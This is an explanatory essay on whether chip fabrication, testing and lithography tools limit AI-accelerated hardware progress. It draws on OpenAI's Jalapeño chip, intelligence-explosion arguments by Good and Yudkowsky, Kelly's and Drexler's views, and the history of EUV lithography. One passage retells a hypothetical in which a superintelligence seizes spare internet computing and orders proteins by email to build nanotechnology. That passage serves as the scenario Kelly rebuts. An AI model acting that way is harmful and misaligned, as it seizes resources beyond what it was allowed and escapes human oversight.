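# Chip-making machines, prototype testing and the limits they set on AI-driven hardware progress

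## What stands between a chip design and a working chip?

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny electrical switches, and the wiring that joins them. An AI chip has many billions of transistors. Companies make chips in a fab, a factory that builds many copies at once on a silicon wafer, usually a disc 30 centimeters across. Machines print patterns on the wafer, deposit thin films, etch material away, clean the surface and measure the result, and they repeat these steps hundreds of times. The full recipe for one generation of chips is called a process. Many companies that design chips don't own a fab and send their designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan, which runs the same process for many customers.

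AI systems now do a growing part of the engineering. If they do it much faster, does hardware also improve much faster, or do building and testing limit the pace?

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a convenient example because its makers have published part of its timeline. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced it in June 2026 as its first chip for inference, or running a trained AI model to answer users. OpenAI designed the chip, the semiconductor company Broadcom turned the design into something a fab could make, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

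### From specification to tape-out

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI runs short of data-center power before money or floor space, so its chip team aimed for the most AI output per watt. Writing the specification is thinking work, and so is the next step, choosing the architecture, which means deciding how many computing cores the chip has, where its memory sits and how data moves between them.

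Logic design turns the architecture into code. Engineers work out what the chip does at each tick of its clock and write it in RTL (register-transfer level) code, which software translates into a network of logic gates. BLU's *Silicon Design* (2019), a slide deck for newcomers, gives a minimal example, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1.

Functional verification checks that a design meets its specification before the chip is made. Engineers simulate the design on ordinary computers, prove some of its properties mathematically, or load it onto an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate another chip's logic at lower speed. When OpenAI applied its models to circuits for the chip company AMD, a model proposed each rewrite and then ran commercial design tools to check that the circuit still behaved as before. Verification requires both thinking about what could go wrong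 and a great deal of computing.

The next step is layout, in which software places every gate and routes every wire while engineers steer it toward a small, fast, low-power chip. BLU's deck lists the checks that close this stage: timing simulations, a comparison of the gate network with the original code, a comparison of the layout with the gate network, and a check that the layout obeys the fab's design rules. This work is mostly computing. Once the layout passes, the company sends the final file to the fab for a first batch of samples, a step called tape-out.

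A high-performance chip on a leading process usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and credits its own models with part of the speed. Shan and colleagues count about sixteen months because they start from the first hiring in mid-2024, so both figures can be right. A line at the top of OpenAI's June announcement gives nine months from design to "production", but the body gives tape-out as the end point, and the later dates fit only tape-out.

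A design can also stop before it is manufactured. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes Redwood, an AI processor from the company Architect Labs. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company claims that its AI then generated and verified the logic on its own, and that the whole job took under two weeks. Redwood has not been taped out and runs on an FPGA. Its claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt over a small Nvidia computer is based on a projection of how the design would perform if Samsung manufactured it.

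### From tape-out to production

After tape-out, a specialist shop makes the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. For each mask layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes it through the mask, develops it and etches the pattern. The circuit-board supplier ALLPCB gives round figures of about 40 masks for a 28-nanometer process, 60 for 14 nanometers and 80 or more for 7 nanometers (the names of successive generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones). These layers help explain why fabrication takes months, because the fab must finish each one before starting the next. At one day per layer, 80 layers would take 80 days. Part of that time is spent processing the wafers, and part is spent waiting for a free machine.

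Masks also make mistakes expensive. In ALLPCB's example of a simple controller chip on an older process, a tape-out has a fixed cost of $900,000 and each wafer costs another $4,000. The total cost per wafer is $94,000 for a run of ten and $4,090 for a run of ten thousand. A company that finds a fault in its first ten wafers may have to pay for new masks and wait for the fab to schedule another run. For this reason, AnySilicon's *ASIC Design Flow*, an industry guide, warns that early errors in specification or architecture can become very costly after tape-out.

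According to a contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki, the manufacturer probes each chip while it is still part of the finished wafer, sorts good from bad, and usually tests more thoroughly after packaging. A packaged chip may have heat problems that the first test misses. The share of manufactured chips that work is called the yield, and designers can raise it. Jalapeño's layout, for example, allows for faulty cores and memory channels, so a chip with a small defect need not be discarded.

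Packaging, another manufacturing step, encloses the chip and connects it to the rest of the system. It is demanding for AI processors because the package also holds stacks of fast memory right beside the computing chip.

The next stage is bring-up, when engineers power the first samples, look for faults and get real software running. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, and by late August 2026, according to Shan and colleagues, it had done only three months of bring-up, which leaves about six months for masks, wafers and packaging. The team could do other work during those six months. BLU's deck puts firmware, drivers, compilers and test patterns in parallel with the path to silicon, and OpenAI built a simulator of Jalapeño that comes within 5% of the real chip's measured performance, though that accuracy could be confirmed only once there was a chip to measure.

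Bring-up alternates quickly between thinking and physical testing, and during it engineers can change software much faster than silicon. In less than two weeks, the Jalapeño team more than doubled the chip's output at some settings by changing software. Meanwhile, a revised version of the silicon, with roughly 25% more performance per watt, was still being fabricated.

A chip that works on a laboratory bench may still fail after a year in a hot data center. Qualification tests whether a chip, machine or process is reliable enough for production. Engineers run samples for long periods under heat and electrical stress and count the failures. Testing more samples gives better statistics, but some faults appear only after weeks of stress, so much of qualification is waiting. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) reports that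 production qualification was still under way. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI would be gathering reliability data with its data-center partners through January.

The last stage is volume production. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about thirteen months after tape-out, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that this meant a limited number of systems. Shan and colleagues expect output to climb gradually through 2027, with most of it coming at the end of that year. An experienced company can move faster, but not ten times faster. Shan and colleagues date the equivalent tape-out of Nvidia's Rubin chip to October 2025 and the first customer shipments of Rubin systems to around August 2026, about ten months later.

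Chip production dates tend to move. Early in 2025, TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI would send its first chip to TSMC within months and that mass production would probably begin in 2026. AnySilicon advises planners to schedule a chip as a series of phases, each with time for repeats, rather than set a single date. It considers a plan without these buffers inaccurate.

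### Three kinds of improvement

Jalapeño is a new chip design made on an existing process, an improved version of TSMC's 3-nanometer generation. TSMC already ran this process and had the machines for it, so OpenAI and Broadcom had to prove only that the chip worked. The physical part of such a project, from masks to qualification, takes on the order of a year.

Developing a new process on existing machines takes more work. The fab's engineers change the recipe, perhaps to shrink the transistor or change its shape, and must then find settings that produce it reliably across hundreds of steps. They run test wafers, measure them, adjust the recipe and run more. A change at one step can cause a defect that shows up only many steps later, so some test wafers have to go through most or all of the recipe. The fab must also qualify the process itself. Developing a process usually takes on the order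 of several years. The new process is useful only once someone has designed a chip for it, taped that chip out and taken it through every step that Jalapeño went through.

If a chip depends on a new kind of machine, the machine's maker first has to design it, obtain parts that may never have been made before, build a prototype, print or etch test wafers with it, and then ship and install production models. A fab must then finish a process around the machine before chips made with that process can reach customers. EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's leading chips, took decades to develop.

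These stages overlap. Chip designers start work from provisional design rules while the fab is still tuning its process, and fabs experiment on prototype machines. But the overlap saves only some of the time, because the last full test of a new machine is whether it can make a working chip, and that chip has to go through the fab like any other.

AI could make new designs arrive much faster while barely speeding up the other two kinds of improvement. A company would then make better and better use of a manufacturing process that still improved at the old rate.

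### Lag and throughput

"Fast" can mean short lag or high throughput. Lag is the time from starting a step to having its result, however many units go through. Throughput is the number of units finished per unit of time.

Take a large fab that finishes 3,000 wafers a day, each of which spends 90 days inside. The number of wafers in the building at any moment is the product of the two:

wafers in progress = throughput × lag = 3,000 per day × 90 days = 270,000

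Suppose the owner builds an identical fab next door. Throughput doubles to 6,000 wafers a day, but the lag stays at 90 days, so an engineer waits just as long to learn whether a new chip works.

Jalapeño gives a feel for the proportions. In December 2026 Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in one data center. Shan and colleagues put a system of 128 chips at roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would feed about 1,900 systems, or some 240,000 chips, if none of the power went to cooling. The main piece of silicon in each package is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and around sixty pieces of that size fit on a wafer. The whole order then comes to 4,000 wafers at perfect yield and perhaps 6,000 at a realistic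 one. For the fab in the example that is two days' output. The first of those wafers would still emerge three months after it went in. (OpenAI does not, of course, have such a fab to itself, and it also needs memory and packaging, which is part of why the real ramp is slower.)

Throughput usually matters most for producing chips, but lag matters more for improving them, because each attempt builds on the result of the last. With a lag of 90 days, a team can complete about four such attempts a year. It can test a hundred variants in parallel, and often should, but it has to choose them all before seeing any of the results, so investigating a question raised by those results takes another round.

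Companies get around part of this delay by working on several generations at once. In August 2026, when Jalapeño had not yet passed qualification, OpenAI described its second generation as deep in development and its third as taking shape. New chips can therefore come out more often than the delay for any one chip would suggest. But if Jalapeño develops a fault after six months in a data center, OpenAI will be able to apply what it learns only to successors whose designs are still open.

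## Why might the physical world limit progress driven by software?

In 1965, long before AI helped to design a chip, the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that such a machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, he concluded (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). The phrase now means rapid, accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI.

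Good's premise covers designing a better machine but not building it. If the machine is only a program, building it means copying a file, but for a chip, someone still has to make masks, process wafers and test the result. Those steps took about a year for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip.

Another gap in his argument, unrelated to factories, is that each new design might be only slightly better than the last. CITP Blog, from a technology policy center at Princeton, tests this on computer chess, where a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The choice of scale explains some of that difference, because every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. But if returns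 on thinking do diminish, both software and hardware progress will slow, whereas a physical delay would hold hardware back even if every new design were a large improvement.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky added a timetable to Good's argument. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" that November and was still revising it five years later. In the later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), he begins by asking what happens if computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers do the research. His answer, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, is that computing speed doubles every two years of work, and that if programs do the work, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the programs experience them.

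The first doubling then takes two calendar years. The programs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computing speed passes every finite level within four years.

Someone replying on the Extropians mailing list that same month objected that chips would reach the limits of photolithography, the printing of patterns with light, and would then have to wait for nanotechnology. Photolithography kept improving for decades, so the objection was at least premature, but it did point to something the essay had left out. "Two years of work" at a chip company includes exposing wafers and waiting for machines as well as thinking, and a faster computer speeds up only the thinking.

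Yudkowsky treated the problem more carefully in late 2008, during a long written debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later collected in a book. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) began by using money to distinguish weak feedback from strong feedback. In the weak case, someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. Total earnings after *t* years are then 100,500*t* instead of 100,000*t*, which is still linear growth. In the strong case, someone holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the fortune grows exponentially, as 100,000 × 1.04^*t*. Yudkowsky suggested telling the two apart by adding money to each system and checking whether its growth rate then rises.

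He then applied the same test to Intel. A commenter, Tim Tyler, had argued that chip progress was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky imagined making Intel's engineers use computers from 1998, and then giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but learn nothing from the design. He took Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, and guessed that the doubling time would change to 17 or 19 months. Ten years of doublings at the 18-month rate multiplies computing power by about a hundred, so on his guess a hundredfold change in the engineers' computers would alter the pace of progress by about 6%.

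Yudkowsky admitted that this was a guess, and a commenter disputed it. The commenter wrote that nobody could simulate a current chip on a 1998 computer, and that better simulation had made possible the recent steps from 65 to 45 and then 32 nanometers. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a cost that would be small for the company, but he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception. Another commenter thought the real bottleneck was getting 45- and 32-nanometer circuits to work reliably.

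It matters which of them was right. Faster computers might do little for Intel because the engineers' thinking is the slow part, in which case faster engineers would help a great deal. But if the reason is that everyone is waiting for test wafers, faster engineers wouldn't help much either. Yudkowsky's thought experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

His next step assumes that thinking is the slow part. Suppose the engineers are uploads, human minds running as software on the chips that their own factories make. In the ordinary world, computing speed *s* grows exponentially with calendar time *t*:

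s = e^t

(One unit of *t* is the time in which speed grows 2.7-fold, about 26 months if it doubles every 18.) Human brains have always run at the same speed, so the historical record fits equally well if speed really depends on *y*, the total time that researchers have experienced. For uploads the two differ, because experienced time accumulates at the speed of the computers:

dy/dt = s = e^y

To solve this, move everything that contains *y* to one side, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrate:

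y = −ln(C − t), and so s = 1/(C − t)

*C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. As *t* approaches *C*, speed goes to infinity. If the uploads begin at human speed and the old doubling time was 18 months, *C* comes to 26 months. Speed reaches twice the starting level after 13 months, four times after 19½ and eight times after about 23. (Yudkowsky's prose version has doublings after 18 months, then nine, and so on, which add up to 36 months, because in that version the researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling.)

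Yudkowsky didn't expect infinite speed, and he applied the equation to a case in which chips in the ordinary world would stagnate from 2020 to 2030, until a hard-won breakthrough restarted progress. If the uploads started at human speed in 2008, they would reach the start of this stagnation after eight doublings, running 256 times faster than a person, so the ten years would last two weeks on the calendar.

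Those two weeks would have to contain ten years of experiments as well as ten years of thought. A wafer that now spends 90 days in a fab would have to be finished in about eight and a half hours. If the fab stayed at its old speed, the uploaded engineers would experience each 90-day wait as 63 years. Yudkowsky addresses this by explicitly assuming that robotics improves on the same curve as chips and gives the researchers fast sensors and manipulators. He also runs the rest of humanity on the same chips, so that customers and investors keep up, and assumes that the technology hasn't yet hit physical limits.

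He called the scenario wholly unrealistic and meant it only to show how strong feedback changes a growth curve. Hanson replied in the comments that the model was extremely stark and omitted what even the simplest standard growth models include.

### If sensing and handling are the scarce resource

Yudkowsky also wrote down what happens when the assumption about robots fails. He calls the scarce resource sensorimotor bandwidth, which is roughly how much researchers can observe and manipulate in a given time. In that case *y* counts the sensorimotor time that researchers have used, and a new function, R_sm, gives the speed of sensors and manipulators after that much use:

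dy/dt = R_sm(y)

He did not propose a shape for R_sm, and the result depends on that shape. The table shows four possible shapes, with today's speed set to 1.

| How sensing and handling improve | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | dy/dt = 1 | Hardware improves at the old rate, however fast the researchers think |
| They improve up to a ceiling, M times today's speed | dy/dt approaches M | Hardware progress settles at M times the old rate |
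| They gain a fixed amount, *a*, with each year of use | dy/dt = 1 + ay | Accumulated research time grows exponentially but never becomes infinite |
| They double with every ten years of use | dy/dt = e^(ky), with k = ln 2 / 10 | Speed becomes infinite after about 14 years |

The last row shows that even slow improvement in the physical tools can produce a blow-up if it compounds indefinitely. The second row is probably closest to current chip-making. More machines would shorten a wafer's waits between steps, but a quicker robot arm or a sharper camera would save little of the processing time itself. The same is true of a reliability test that runs until a fault appears. R_sm for a fab might therefore rise fast at first and then flatten, at least until someone invents a different way to make chips. The height of that ceiling is an empirical question on which the 2008 essay has no data.

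Yudkowsky accepted that this kind of limit could exist. When Hanson pressed him, he wrote that a process folded back on itself can "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. The skeptics also allow that a physical limit could exist, so the two sides disagree about the curve of returns on investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down its assumed returns formally and state which versions history had already ruled out.

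Another limitation of R_sm is that its equation counts hours of sensing and handling as if researchers learned the same amount from each one. A better thinker might learn more from an hour of measurement, and much of the argument over Kevin Kelly's essay is about how much more.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, also published his essay, *Thinkism*, in late 2008. He accepts that a machine smarter than a human is possible and may well arrive before 2045, but says "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

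Kelly is replying to a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how to design artificial proteins. It orders them by email from laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He says the people who tell it assume that a clever enough mind could solve any problem by thinking, a belief he calls thinkism.

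His main example is aging. He argues that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells metabolize slowly. He makes the same point about nuclear fusion, which no AI could get working in a day by thinking about past experiments. In particle physics, researchers a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without building a very large collider. Engineers also need prototypes and failures before they get results.

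Kelly anticipates the reply that a computer could simulate the experiments. He agrees that simulations of atoms and cells can run much faster than the real thing, but says someone must check them against real atoms and cells, and those checks take as long as the real process. The first full test of a model that predicts how a cell will look in five years therefore takes five years.

He still hopes that, with AI, the rate of discovery will be "significantly accelerated," and he expects a superintelligence to ask questions that no human would. He concludes that people will keep waiting for the singularity (the moment when progress outruns human understanding) and will realize only later that it has already happened, bringing unforeseen benefits instead of instant immortality.

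Kelly makes a good case that discovery won't be instant, but he gives no rate, and "significantly accelerated" could mean twice as fast or a hundred times as fast. Estimating a rate would require knowing how long each experiment takes, how many must happen one after another, and how much of the present schedule is thinking time. His examples also tend to be slow ones. Testing a treatment for aging in people could take decades, whereas a fab produces chips from a new design in months.

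The point about simulation applies more directly to chips, but it affects some kinds of improvement much more than others. Once OpenAI had checked its Jalapeño simulator against the real chip, engineers could run as many software experiments on the simulator as they liked. Similarly, a manufacturer that has measured its transistors can give designers a model that serves many chips. Checking a model takes calendar time mostly when engineers try something new, such as a new process or a new kind of machine, because the old measurements may no longer apply. A new design on a familiar process needs less time for checking.

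### Faster, smaller, parallel and better-chosen experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, splits his argument into two questions: how much evidence a thinker needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster.

As for evidence, the post lists discoveries that people could have made much earlier. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight took place in 1783. Craftsmen made lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. The post also cites a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find.

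That may be true, but these cases can't establish it. They were picked with hindsight, and a list of discoveries for which the evidence really was missing would look quite different. The people who recognized Napoleon had already seen many pictures of him, so most of the information came from outside the 168 bits. An AI with access to every measurement a fab has ever taken would have a similar advantage on that fab's existing process, but much less to go on with a material that nobody has yet deposited on a wafer.

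*Think Twice* proposes speeding up experimental work by running each experiment faster, using less material, running many at once and choosing better experiments. It describes a drug-screening robot that tests 1,536 compounds per cycle, using 23 nanoliters of each. It also gives the hypothetical example of dropping a grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

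Some of these methods would help chip development more than others. The robot raises throughput without shortening the lag, and so would running a thousand test wafers side by side. Shrinking an experiment shortens it when its duration depends on size, as with a falling weight, but a chip is already tiny and its time in the fab depends mainly on the number of steps. Choosing better experiments looks more promising because it can reduce the number of rounds that must run in sequence. At 90 days per round, going from twenty rounds to five would cut the total from almost five years to fifteen months. The post dates from 2013, too early to show whether AI can make that kind of cut in process development.

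*Think Twice* gives the only estimate of an overall rate of innovation in the exchange. It puts innovation during the Second World War at three to four times the pace of a similar period before it, and attributes the increase to larger budgets, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration. The post calls this factor subjective, and it is probably generous, since Britain had working radar stations before the war began. Even if the factor is accurate, it is far smaller than the ten-million-fold increase in thinking speed that the same post describes for a hypothetical superintelligence.

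The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. *Think Twice* grants that someone must verify models with physical experiments, and adds that the verified parts can then run at millions of times real speed. Kelly could accept both statements. They disagree about how much will still need verifying, which has to be settled with evidence from particular fields.

### Designing ahead of the tools

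If thinking is fast and building is slow, designers can prepare while they wait. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of nanotechnology, described how this could happen in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined assemblers, molecule-sized machines that would build objects by putting individual atoms in place. Nobody could make one, but engineers could already simulate molecules, so Drexler expected companies and governments to start designing products for assemblers before the first assembler existed. He called this the "design-ahead process." Engineers would allow margins for error and prepare alternatives, so that many of the designs would work the first time anyone built them. Years of design work could then turn into hardware very suddenly.

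Drexler expected AI to enlarge that jump. He sketched an AI system the size of a coffee mug that thinks a million times faster than a brain, draws fifteen megawatts, and finishes a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds. He also considered the objection that Kelly would later make, and wrote that experiments would slow such a system, "but not so much as one might expect."

His reason is specific to assemblers. He argues that engineers run many experiments today because they handle atoms in large, uncontrolled groups, which he calls bulk technology. Nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because tiny cracks depend on the details of how it was forged. Assemblers would make objects to exact specifications, so calculation could replace most tests. They would also build laboratory equipment in minutes, so engineers would not have to order special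 parts or wait for shipping.

Drexler classes chip-making as bulk technology, in a line that runs from chipped flint to silicon. Transistors have shrunk enormously since he wrote, but fabs still deposit and etch material in bulk, and small variations in the process still matter. His argument that AI engineers could skip most experiments therefore applies to a technology that doesn't exist, and by the same reasoning chip engineers will still need tests.

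The tools needed to build a design can also take centuries to arrive. Leonardo da Vinci drew workable ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone could make good ones. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* groups his chain drives with Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computer, since both needed precisely machined parts that their inventors couldn't get. Drexler points out that Leonardo's flying machines failed instead because nobody yet understood aerodynamics. Designing ahead helps when engineers know the relevant physical laws and lack only the tools, but not when they would have to build something to find out how it behaves.

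No one has built an assembler yet. In 2025 Drexler released free software for designing molecular machines, and Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) gives the example of a tiny differential gear that exists only in simulation because current chemistry can't make it. In his newsletter, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler concedes that a long chain of developments remains, through several generations of materials and devices, but maintains that design will be the bottleneck and AI will set the pace. The lack of an assembler after four decades doesn't prove him wrong, since few people worked on the problem and none had today's AI. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also makes a fair point in his favor, that people may build a tool sooner if they can see what it would be good for.

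Chip companies already sometimes start designing a chip before its manufacturing process is final. AI could extend this practice, so that a finished design is waiting whenever a new process is ready. But designers who are unsure how the transistors will behave have to leave safety margins for slow ones, and so give up some of the performance that the new process was supposed to provide.

Designing ahead is harder across several steps, where each tool is needed to make the next. In the same book, Drexler writes that such a sequence can take many years even if every step rests on well-understood principles, because each step brings its own problems to solve. A chip that depends on a new lithography machine comes at the end of such a sequence.

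## Why did the newest chip-printing machines take decades to develop?

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in 1986. The first phone with a chip printed by EUV lithography came out 33 years later, in 2019. The Dutch company ASML developed the machines and is still the only one that sells them. How much AI engineers could have shortened those 33 years depends on how much of the time was spent on thinking rather than on building, testing and raising money.

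### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine projects a reduced image of the mask onto the resist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. When ASML started in 1984, chipmakers used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometers, and they later moved in steps to 193 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, about a fourteenth as long.

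No lamp or ordinary laser is bright enough at 13.5 nanometers, so the machine makes its light by heating tin. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* describes the source that Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues built at ASML and its subsidiary Cymer. Every second, a nozzle shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometers across, through a vacuum chamber. A first laser pulse flattens each droplet into a wider target. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser then turns the target into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light and sends it through a small opening, the intermediate focus, into the rest of the machine. The source power that ASML reports is the power of the light at this opening.

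Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. A plain metal mirror would also absorb nearly all of the light. EUV mirrors therefore have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the manufacturer spaces the layers so that these reflections add up. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing material wherever the pattern should stay dark. More mirrors shrink the mask's image and focus it on the resist.

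According to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, the mask and the stage carrying the wafer move in exact step during the exposure, so that the image sweeps across one rectangular field. The stage then shifts to the next field and the sweep starts again.

All those mirrors waste most of the light. Fomenkov and colleagues give the example of a machine in which the light reflects ten times between the intermediate focus and the wafer, and each mirror returns at most 67% of it:

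0.67^10 ≈ 0.018

Less than 2% of the EUV light gets past the mirrors, and other losses reduce it further. To print 100 wafers an hour, the machine needs about 0.55 watts at the wafer, which takes more than 200 watts at the intermediate focus. The laser has to deliver more than 20,000 watts, because only about 5% of its energy becomes usable EUV light and the collector can't catch all of that light. The older 193-nanometer machines print 200 wafers an hour with a 90-watt source.

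### From the first images to the first phone

In 1981, American researchers began testing whether soft X-rays, as people then called this light, could form images for microscopes and telescopes. Kinoshita started thinking about chips in 1984. When he showed his images in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe that anyone had made a picture by bending X-rays, according to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history for a research center at Georgetown University. Also in 1986, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs proposed a similar idea to the US government. The reviewers criticized it and wrote that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometers, a size that leading chips passed in the early 2000s.

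Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote a 30-page paper on what became known as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography over a Christmas break and presented it in 1988. He recalls in *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, that the reception was so hostile that he went home vowing never to mention the subject again. A week later an executive at Bell Labs called him, and then persuaded the US Department of Energy to pay for research at the national laboratories. In 1992 Intel approved $200 million for its own research. The researchers adopted the name "extreme ultraviolet" in 1993, partly to avoid confusion with an older kind of X-ray lithography that had failed.

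The next phase was largely organizational. In 1997 a group of chipmakers led by Intel formed a company, EUV LLC, that hired three national laboratories to develop the technology. Its three-year program grew to six years (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008, *EUV LLC*). ASML also began its EUV program in 1997, formed a European consortium with the German optics maker Zeiss and others in 1998, and joined forces with the American group in 1999.

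In 2001 ASML gave a small team modest resources to build a prototype. Five years later it shipped two demonstration machines, to the research center imec in Belgium and a university site in Albany, New York. The Albany team made the first full-field test chips in 2008. In late 2010 a pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, went to a Samsung research facility, and in 2013 ASML shipped its first production model. Samsung's Galaxy Note10 phones followed in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's program, said that year that he had once naively expected volume production in 2006, which made the technology 13 years late.

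Nine of those years came after the first machine reached a customer. According to Benschop, this was because the early machines printed too few wafers an hour for anyone to make money with them, and chipmakers then needed one or two generations of their own processes to learn how to use them. The low output was mostly due to the light source.

### A light source twenty times too weak

ASML wanted a 100-watt light source for the NXE:3100, but the machines that customers received ran at about 10 watts. The table tracks the power at the intermediate focus and compares it with the 200 watts that Fomenkov and colleagues say is needed for 100 wafers an hour.

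| When | Source | Power | Share of 200 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Demonstration machines, using an electrical discharge instead of a laser | about 10 W | 5% |
| 2011 | NXE:3100 machines at customers' sites | up to 10 W | 5% |
| 2011–2012 | Research source with a separately triggered laser | 30 W | 15% |
| 2013 | Research source with the added first pulse | 50 W | 25% |
| From mid-2014 | First production machines, including some at customers' sites | 40 W, later 100 W | 20–50% |
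| Around the start of 2016 | Modified production source, running for one hour | 210 W | 105% |
| 2017 | ASML demonstration | 250 W | 125% |

The figures from 2011 to 2016 come from Fomenkov and colleagues, who say they plot only power that a source held for at least an hour at a steady dose of light. The 2007 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* and may have been measured differently. EE Times' *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone* reports the last figure and quotes an ASML director's joke that when he worked at Cymer, the date for reaching 250 watts "was always next year."

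From 2011 to the start of 2016, the light source's power doubled about every 13 or 14 months. Engineers achieved this by changing how the laser hit the tin. In the first NXE:3100 sources, each passing droplet acted as a mirror that completed the laser and made it fire. This was simple and perfectly timed, but nobody could control the shape of the pulse. The next design used a small laser to start each pulse and a chain of amplifiers to strengthen it. The one after that added an initial pulse to spread out the droplet.

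More of the increase in EUV power between 2011 and 2013 came from working out how to prepare the tin than from building a bigger laser. Conversion efficiency tripled over that period, while laser power grew by half. In 2011, about 8,000 watts of laser light reached the droplets and 0.8% of it became usable EUV light, which produced 64 watts at the plasma and up to 10 at the intermediate focus. By 2013, the laser delivered 12,000 watts and the efficiency was 2.5%, which produced 300 watts at the plasma and 50 at the intermediate focus.

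The light source also had to be more powerful than first planned. In the early 1990s developers expected to need only a few watts. Around 2000 they expected to need 50 watts, partly because designers had added mirrors to sharpen the image, and each added mirror absorbed some of the light. Chipmakers had also learned to print fine patterns on their 193-nanometer machines by using several exposures. An EUV machine had to beat those machines on cost, so it also had to print more wafers an hour.

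Tin creates a further difficulty because the plasma sprays it at the collector, a large and very smooth mirror that is expensive to replace. ASML fills the chamber with thin hydrogen, which slows the fastest particles. Some of the hydrogen splits into single atoms, which combine with tin on the mirror to form a gas that pumps can remove:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

The gas can break down again and put tin back on the mirror, so it has to leave quickly. By 2017 collectors had survived more than 100 billion pulses, which is about 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. Developers had set an early target of 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, for the most critical parts of the source.

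### What took the time

Benschop's 13 years are a better measure of the delay than the full 33. In 1986 no chipmaker needed EUV. Even a chipmaker with a working machine would have found a cheaper way to print the chips of the day. Although the hostile reviewers were wrong about the distant future, they correctly saw that existing methods could still improve a great deal.

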